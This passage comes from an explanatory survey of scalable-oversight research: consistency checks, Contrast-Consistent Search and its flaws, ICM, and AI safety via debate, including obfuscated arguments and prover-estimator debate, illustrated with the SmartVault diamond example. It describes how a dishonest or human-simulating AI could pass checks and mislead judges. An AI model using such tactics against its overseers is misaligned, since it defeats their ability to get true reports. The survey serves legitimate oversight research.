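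The researchers then told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while failures on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and failures on Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five more failures, so it is weak evidence of harm. But there was no sign that training a system to pass one check would make it pass others.

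In a test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Lawyers can agree that this is a mistake even if they disagree about who should get bail.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Testers would like to use consistency as a substitute for accuracy when no answers are available. Forecasting is a good way to test whether this works because the correct answers become known later. Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the tested models' training data ended, and all resolved before September 2024. They used their ten rules to link the questions into sets and had a model reject sets that lacked the intended logical structure.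 They then collected forecasts from eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

They compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. With the trader's profit as the measure of inconsistency, some of the correlations were:

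| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Disjunction (A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure is based on how far the answers stray from those of a forecaster who samples outcomes from a single model of the world. It gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency tracked accuracy overall, but much of the correlation came from a few checks. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be slightly worse at forecasting.

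Better models may simply be better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and report, for comparison, that error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. The combined consistency measures correlated somewhat more strongly. However, there were few forecasters, and the researchers left out those with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

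The correlations also concern whole forecasters, so they may help a tester choose between two systems. But they don't establish whether a particular answer is right, which is what a judge asking about the diamond needs to know.

Paleka and colleagues next tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. They replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for a set of related questions with the prices a trader would use to exploit their inconsistency. These prices satisfy the consistency rule. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably help with other rules or make the forecasts more accurate. They point out that a forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to everything. The correlations came from models not trained to pass the checks, and may not hold after such training.

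### Searching for answers by their consistency

Researchers can use consistency to look for answers inside a model instead of marking the answers it gives. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS trains a probe like the one Villuri and colleagues used on logic puzzles, but without labels.

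The researchers first write two texts for each yes-or-no question, one ending with "Yes" and one with "No". They run the language model on both and record the activations. They then subtract the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" activations from those of each "No" text. Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two sets of activations would come from the last word.

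The probe converts the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

over all the questions. The consistency term, on the left, penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. On its own, it would accept a probe that always gave 0.5. The confidence term, on the right, pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. On its own, it would accept a probe that always gave 0. These examples show how the terms work together:

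| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would have this structure. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for any general preference for one answer, while a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with incorrectly answered questions to encourage the model to keep making mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

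The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They describe how conjunctions could be used to decide without labels, but only in principle.

### Other features with the same structure

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the word "banana". Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 too.

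Their other theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Given any probe and any set of answers to the questions, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one. This reverses the probe's answer but doesn't change the consistency term. It doesn't change the confidence term either, if that term treats probabilities near 0 and 1 alike, as it does in the researchers' corrected version of the loss. So for every probe and every set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

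The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A simple probe may also be unable to express an arbitrary property. The probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which probes training would find.

Researchers asked a language model with 70 billion parameters whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of probes trained with contrast-consistent search (CCS) fell to about 50% on the reviews. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The researchers caution that the probes may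 not have represented her beliefs, and could instead have detected whether the word giving her opinion matched the final word in the text.

CCS also gave answers similar to those of a standard statistical method that finds the direction of greatest variation in the activations and has no consistency rule. This suggests that the original results came mostly from using pairs of texts and owed little to the consistency term. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, to remove prominent features unrelated to the question. This could remove "Banana" and "Shed", but it might not remove a feature that represents what people believe, because that feature would be closely related to the question.

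### Labels that predict each other

Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, adds a stronger requirement than negation. The method comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, whose gender-prediction task appeared in the previous section. ICM looks for a complete set of labels in which each label is easy for a pretrained model to predict from all the others. If D is the set of labelled examples, its score is

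U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true". Without this penalty, the method could do well by giving every example the same label.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the new set of labels if the score improves. It sometimes keeps the new set even if the score falls, but less often as the search goes on.

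The paper illustrates the score with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The rule against contradictions requires exactly one claim in each pair to be labelled true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set that labels honesty and correct code as more harmless scores highest on predictability, because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

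The researchers used the labels to train the model that had produced them and compared the accuracy with other methods:

| Task | Trained on supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

ICM nearly matched the supplied labels in the first two tasks, where they were correct answers, and did better than them in the last, where they were individual human opinions. Most of this success came from predictability. Removing the rule against contradictions made little difference on the misconceptions task, but on the task of choosing between replies, it made ICM give every example the same label almost every time.

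When the researchers secretly decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of ICM and related methods. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and proves that these methods succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data.

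That condition is hard to verify for a hidden variable. "The diamond is in the vault" and "someone watching the footage would think the diamond is in the vault" are both single, coherent concepts, and in ordinary text one is nearly always true when the other is. ICM would find whichever the model associates more strongly with the wording of the task.

Tests by Canavan and colleagues support this concern. The methods tested included CCS and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly labels examples using its own previous labels as a guide. Besides the trouble with political claims described earlier, most methods had difficulty with online comments that varied in more than one way. They identified toxic comments well but did poorly on a less prominent quality. Averaging several probes or adding easy labelled examples helped only sometimes.

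### Coherent answers that are false

Suppose a fake screen makes the footage of the vault look normal. The human simulator gives a probability of 0.97 to "the diamond is there" and 0.03 to its negation. The predictor's probability that the diamond is there is 0.04, so the direct translator gives 0.04 and 0.96. Both pairs add up to 1, so a trader can't make a guaranteed profit from either. The human simulator even has a slightly lower CCS loss, 0.0009 compared with 0.0016, because its answer is more confident.

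Checking answers against more rules of probability doesn't help as long as the evidence stays the same. In the simple version of the problem, the human simulator runs exact inference in a Bayes net, so its answers all come from a single probability distribution and satisfy the rules for negation and conjunction, Bayes' rule and every other law of probability. Real people often break these rules, so a system that faithfully imitated a real person would fail some checks. But training it to pass them would only make it simulate a more logical person who had seen the same footage.

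An honest system can also fail a consistency check. If the predictor's conclusions conflict, a direct translator will report the conflict, so a judge who rejects every inconsistent system may reject an honest one.

Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar weakness, since a model can repeat a mistake. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own measure of correctness with several others. One of these used internal representations to measure how far repeated answers agree in meaning. On maths questions, its average AUC across five models was only 0.567, little better than guessing.

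Economists have long used surveys to ask people how much they would pay for things with no market price, such as cleaner rivers. They can't check the answers directly, so they judge them by whether they change in sensible ways. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these methods to six language models. They distinguish theoretical validity (whether answers change as theory predicts) from convergent validity (whether different ways of measuring the same thing agree). Criterion validity would compare the answers with something closer to the truth, such as real payments, but language models don't make payments that could be used for this comparison.

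The models advised a household on whether to vote for a plan to improve water quality. The researchers varied the plan, the region, the household's income and the annual tax, and collected 16,200 votes. Support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this test in the first round, voting "yes" all 600 times for a household with an income of $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. A larger region should also be worth at least as much as a smaller area inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o broke this rule in five of eight comparisons.

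The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of theoretical validity that the researchers could score, but their valuations averaged about four and six times those of human respondents. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing shows that the answers are coherent but doesn't show that they are correct. A model could pass with a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant rivers.

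The value of a clean river depends on what people want, so the human figures are not a correct answer either. The diamond, by contrast, has a definite location, which makes the survey only a partial analogy. But the survey shows how two models can satisfy the same rules and give different amounts.

### Whether stricter checks would leave only the truth

Christiano accepts that a coherent answer can be false. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he proposes combining checks with training on questions that people can answer. In the French example, supervisors who can't judge tone can still recognise that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about whether the author is angry or sad. They can also penalise claims about tone that don't fit the sentence's literal meaning, or ask about the same expression in several contexts and compare the answers.

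Each check rules out some bad policies. Christiano thinks the remaining policies either answer truthfully or are very good at making up convincing answers. He finds it fairly plausible that answering everything truthfully is the easiest policy to learn, since the system already has to be truthful about grammar and definitions. This argument is about what training will favour, so the existence of a coherent false policy doesn't refute it. Paleka and colleagues make the related point that passing many different checks should be difficult without a consistent model of the world.

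Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, is more doubtful, for reasons given in the paper. A powerful language model needs to represent other people's beliefs to predict what they write, and those beliefs have much the same logical structure as knowledge. So adding more rules may remove a feature like "Banana" but could leave the beliefs of a simulated person untouched. Burns suggested that there might be few enough such features for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

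The disagreement is partly about whether direct translation or simulating a human is easier to learn, which is still an open question. If checks make simulation harder but don't affect translation, they could make training more likely to produce truthful answers.

Checks across different actions could make simulation harder. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at noon and puts up a screen. In one plan the vault does nothing afterwards, and in another a mechanical arm knocks the screen over at one o'clock. The diamond's location at half past twelve must be the same in both plans, because nothing done at one o'clock can change it. A direct translator gives 0.04 both times. A human simulator gives 0.97 for the first plan but close to 0 for the second, just as it changed its answer when the screen ripped. The judge can see that these answers conflict without knowing where the diamond is.

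A person who saw different evidence each time could reasonably give both of those answers. But the question-answering system has access to the predictor, which had already represented the screen in both cases, so the judge has reason to require matching answers.

If a simulator answered 0.97 for both plans to pass the check, it would contradict the second plan's footage of the empty pedestal, which the judge can see. It could instead imitate a person who had watched the forecast footage for every available plan. This would require much more computation, and the simulator would give the right answer anyway whenever some plan exposed the theft.

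The usefulness of these checks therefore depends on whether any available action would expose the theft to a human viewer. In the hard case from ARC's contest, a convincing simulation has replaced the camera and the controls, so the footage looks normal under every plan. The human simulator can then answer 0.97 each time without contradicting itself or anything the judge can see.

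## Debate between two systems before a judge

A consistency check uses only a system's own answers. A debate adds a second system, which is rewarded for finding mistakes in the first system's answers and getting a judge to see them.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In its simplest form, the game goes as follows:

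1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each of them states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won. The judge's instructions might be to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

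In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects further statements to change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing that it could be expedited.

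If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost. That rule would be unreasonable between friends, but the game is meant for debaters already trained to open with their best answer. After training, people can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

Irving and colleagues base their debate proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

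### Why one line of argument can be enough

A complete case for an answer is a tree of points, replies and replies to those replies, and it may be huge. A debate follows only one path through this tree. It can still be informative because the debaters choose the path, and the one who thinks the answer is wrong will steer toward the weakest part of the case.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits her three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob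 picks the last pair, and Alice has to say which of the two numbers is prime. She says 15. To reject her claim, the judge only has to check a few additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5.

This took four rounds instead of 16 checks. For a range of about a million numbers, it would take 20 rounds. If Alice had given the correct total, she could have divided it correctly every time, and Bob could not have won.

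The paper generalises the example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. Let H be a judge that can quickly check whether a statement is true, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some power of the statement's length (polynomial time). With no debate, the judge can only answer questions it can work out alone. If Alice may say one thing, x, the judge can also answer "yes" to any question for which some x would convince it. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins only if her x holds up against every possible y. Writing ∃ for "there is some" and ∀ for "for every", the classes of problem grow like this:

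| Statements | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is an example. According to the theorem, for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which a debate between perfect players ends in the right answer.

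This result depends on generous assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move. The judge is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem and makes no mistakes about the final statement, whereas we have to work with the human judges available. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a reason to hope that the systems being trained need not share the judge's limits.

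### The last claim in a debate about the vault

A debate of any length must end in a claim the judge can check. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to reveal small parts of something too large for the judge to examine in full, such as a region of an enormous photograph, but only if the debaters cannot fake what they reveal. They point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays covered.

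The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" met this condition. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small classifier that had to name the digit from those pixels alone. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't change its colour. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

A dispute about the SmartVault can sometimes end in the same way. Alice says the diamond is on its pedestal, and Bob says a robber has it and a screen is blocking the camera. Alice denies there is a screen. Bob points out that when the lamp by the door goes off at ten past twelve, the pedestal in the footage stays just as bright. Alice replies that the pedestal has its own light, but Bob says the pedestal got darker the previous night when the same lamp went off. The judge can play the two recordings and see that Bob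 is right. The judge had all of this evidence from the start, but a person watching hours of footage would probably not have compared those two moments.

Suppose that the screen is good enough to darken along with the lamp. Bob can still say that there is a screen, but he has nothing to show the judge. A dishonest Bob would say the same thing if there were no screen, so a judge who gave the diamond a 99.99% chance of being there before the debate should still do so afterwards. Alice wins, and since the game allows both debaters to give the same answer, training on such verdicts would teach both of them to say that the diamond is safe, which is the human simulator's answer.

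Bob's remaining evidence is inside the predictor, which represented the screen to forecast the footage. Some proposals therefore let debaters point to parts of the predictor. Bob could name a group of activations and say that they stand for the screen. The judge can confirm that the activations have the values Bob reports, but not that they stand for the screen.

Debaters could also intervene on the predictor. Bob might predict that if the judge resets those activations to the values they have when nobody brings a screen, the forecast will show an empty pedestal. Alice would have to predict that the diamond will still be there. The judge can check these predictions by running the predictor again. If the pedestal is empty, however, Alice can say that Bob's change removed the diamond from the forecast and had nothing to do with a screen. To decide who is right, the judge needs to know how the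 change affected the predictor's representation of the vault, which is another question about a hidden variable. Bob could strengthen his case with further predictions, such as that the same change makes no difference on nights when the vault is undisturbed. Alice would then need a more elaborate explanation, but she might find one.

Several question-answering systems could also debate how much each internal feature contributes to the forecast. Direct translators should agree because they all describe the same predictor, while human simulators might contradict one another when questioned about unusual cases. But simulators of the same person, working from the same footage, could well agree too.

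### Knowledge that no available argument reaches

ARC has a more general objection to relying on arguments. In its version of the problem, the human already has AI assistants that run experiments and find and evaluate arguments, and the human's Bayes net contains everything the human understands after this process. ARC then considers facts that the predictor represents correctly but the human's net still lacks.

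Such facts could exist because gradient descent, the usual method for training a neural network, doesn't need arguments. It makes many small changes to the network's numbers, each of which slightly improves the network's predictions, whether or not anybody could explain why. ARC expects that people could eventually understand what the predictor has learned with enough time and help, but not with the computation available for training the assistants. The objection therefore doesn't require any fact to be permanently beyond human understanding.

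Debate has a limited effect in this setting. If it teaches the judge to compare lamps and pedestals, a human simulator has to imitate a judge who makes that comparison, so it will report the clumsier screens correctly. The simulator can still give false answers wherever even the best debate within the budget would leave the judge mistaken.

Human expertise has a similar structure. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano observed that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts may rely on concepts they trust from long experience. To persuade a layperson, an honest expert must justify those concepts from simpler principles or do without them, so the argument may be very different from the expert's actual reasons.

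### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, many about physics. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to counter them. For example, debaters would make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant, so the new rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made it. But they found no remedy for one tactic, the obfuscated argument.

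An obfuscated argument is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a few flawed steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed. The paper's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, although nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false. An honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

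Bob's strategy in the prime-counting debate depended on knowing which half of Alice's range was wrong. The PSPACE theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he can work this out. Without that knowledge, he can only guess.

Suppose that an argument has N steps, one of them is flawed, and neither debater can find it. Checking one step at random reveals the flaw with probability 1/N. A judge who starts out undecided between a sound argument with 1,000 steps and an obfuscated one of the same length, and who sees one step pass, should raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to

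1 / (1 + 0.999) ≈ 50.03%

The judge would need to check 950 of the 1,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If the judge has time for that, the debaters might as well write out the whole argument and have someone check it.

The judge also can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano drew some honest physics arguments as trees, which had around 30 parts before they were half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the ends of the branches, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. In one case, the two sides' largest remaining disagreement was whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true.

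They also describe a way to build such arguments without knowing whether the main claim is true. The debater looks for a substantial sub-claim that is probably true if the main claim is true, and has about an even chance of being true if the main claim is false. The debater asserts the sub-claim, argues that it supports the main claim, and repeats the process. If the main claim is false, the debater soon has a collection of plausible falsehoods to build on.

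The same tactic could work in the SmartVault. Alice could divide the predictor's calculation into a million steps and claim that each is consistent with the diamond being on its pedestal. Bob might know from the predictor's overall conclusion that she is wrong but be unable to identify the step where the robber appears. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a long argument only if it has few enough steps for random checks to find a single flaw, or if its conclusion holds unless many steps are flawed. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

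Brown-Cohen (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, reduced the honest debater's work to a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many, but the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that a person could judge. Writing it out avoids obfuscation but gives up most of the advantage of following a single path through the argument.

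### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single path but changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely the sub-claims are to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then has to find a mistake in his probabilities.

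The debate starts with Alice's answer and Bob's probability that the answer to the question is "yes". In each round, Alice declares whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and offers a set of sub-claims that would settle it. Bob then gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. Alice picks one sub-claim, and it becomes the current claim for the next round. In the final round, a human judges the claim directly. Before a scaling factor that changes from round to round, Alice's reward is

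a × (v − p)

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and a is 1 if Alice declared it too low, −1 if she declared it too high and 0 if she accepted it. In the final round, v is 1 if the human judges the claim true and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, v comes from Bob's own probabilities for the sub-claims, so he loses points if he contradicts what he said a round before. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. She also receives a reward at the start that depends on how far Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

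To see how this deals with obfuscation, imagine that Alice offers ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for her conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one of them is false, so the conclusion has no chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with each other. If Alice picks a sub-claim at random and declares 90% too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time:

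0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She gains nothing on average, and saying 90% is too high works no better. Hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help her, because she can't find it either.

But Bob could give the same probabilities when all ten sub-claims are true. An honest Alice would then declare 90% too low and gain 0.1 every time, although Bob's probability for the conclusion was wrong by 1. If each sub-claim breaks down into ten more, Bob can spread his error across more claims. After six levels, he would be wrong by only one in a million about any claim a human judges.

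To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest argument to be stable. A set of sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. When a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims, ρ is 10. ρ can be much lower than the number of sub-claims when a conclusion draws on a lot of overlapping evidence. In the paper's example, the conclusion about a drug depends on what the majority of studies find, and two thirds find that it works. With 600 studies, about 100 of the 400 favourable ones, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

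The protocol multiplies the possible reward by ρ in each round, so that Alice gains more by exposing Bob at the end than she lost in earlier rounds. An honest prover who can answer all the sub-claims and has a ρ-stable argument can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. If a prover lies, some estimator keeps the average payoff lower. With ten sub-claims per level and six levels, finding a single flaw by random choice takes about a million debates. If ρ is 4, roughly 4⁶ = 4,096 debates are enough to produce a useful training signal.

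If the honest prover has only an unstable argument, Bob wins and the protocol rejects a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how debate might support a case that an AI system is safe, also treats stability as a requirement for the protocol to work. How much this limits the protocol depends on how often honest debaters have stable arguments. The physics arguments that required 99% confidence at every branch look unstable, so prover-estimator debate would probably reject the honest ones along with the dishonest ones. An honest debater might have a stable argument for a theft that the predictor infers from dozens of independent traces, but perhaps not for one that it infers from a single altered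 bit.

The definition of stability has changed since the first version of the paper, which had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error. The current version dates from July 2026.

The theorem has other limits. The computation Bob needs scales with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per level. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him. Finally, the theorem assumes that the human judges the last round correctly. If the last claim is about a perfect screen or the meaning of an activation, prover-estimator debate has no advantage over the original game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors by human judges among the problems that still need work.

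### Experiments with a hidden text

To test debate, researchers need an answer key for marking the judge's decisions and debaters who know more than the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, met both needs with QuALITY, a reading test. Two copies of a language model read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, but a tool marked the debaters' quotations as verified if they matched the text. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

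| Method | Language model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and pick the one most likely to convince a judge. This required no answer key. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side. With consultancy, greater persuasiveness made the verdicts less accurate.

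The verified quotations gave the judge reliable evidence for settling each debate. A debater could leave out awkward passages but couldn't invent helpful ones, and the judge could understand any sentence quoted. The debaters' advantage was that they could read a text hidden from the judge, and a reference standard of this type is easy to build. But a judge asking about a predictor's hidden variable has no verified quotations in a language people can read.

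Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including some where the debaters' only advantage over the judge was greater capability. The judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Debate also improved on the judge's unaided answers when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On maths, logic and factual questions without such a text, debate had a small advantage over unaided answers or none.

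Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline, because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. They also let the model choose which answer to defend. With a single consultant, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. When an opponent argued back, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. For hidden variables, this difference matters more than average accuracy, because a system that is usually right can earn a judge's trust and then mislead the judge in the few cases where it is wrong.

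### Measuring the reward for honesty

The judge's accuracy can be misleading for the same reason. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever a model says. In a quick trial on school maths problems, a model free to choose a side picked the right answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would have been just as accurate without evaluating the answers.

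They propose measuring the agent score difference instead, or how much more a model gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after a model argues for that. If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything assigns both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is 0 and honesty gives a model no advantage.

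In a small test with 100 maths problems, some of the debaters had a calculator and the judge did not. Debate had the highest agent score difference of the methods tried. Consultancy did worse than ignoring the model, and the researchers suspect that talking with the consultant made the judge, a small language model, easier to manipulate. Longer debates were no better than short ones, though grade-school maths may be too simple for extra rounds to help.

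This measure gets closer to what a judge of hidden variables needs to know, but calculating it still requires the true answer, because the researchers have to instruct one model to defend that answer and another to attack it. They acknowledge that the results assume models told to lie behave much like dishonest models. A model that had learned to lie through training might be better at it.

### Training the debaters

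The theorems about debate describe systems that have trained until neither can do better, while these experiments mostly used existing models with suitable prompts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions from QuALITY. They started with 1-billion-parameter Llama models and later tried 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Larger language models judged the final claims.

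The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed below or near zero, and its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou argue that the main cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how gradient-based training works, not just the size of their models. Their evidence doesn't separate the two explanations very well. The models couldn't produce coherent sub-claims, the debates were shallow, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 rounds. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments. They say the result doesn't refute the theory, but it does mean nobody should assume a good equilibrium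 will be easy to reach.

### Judges who already expect the system to be right

Judges in most debate experiments have no reason to favour either side at the start, but a person overseeing a capable system usually knows that it tends to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this knowledge affects people's judgement, using difficult two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

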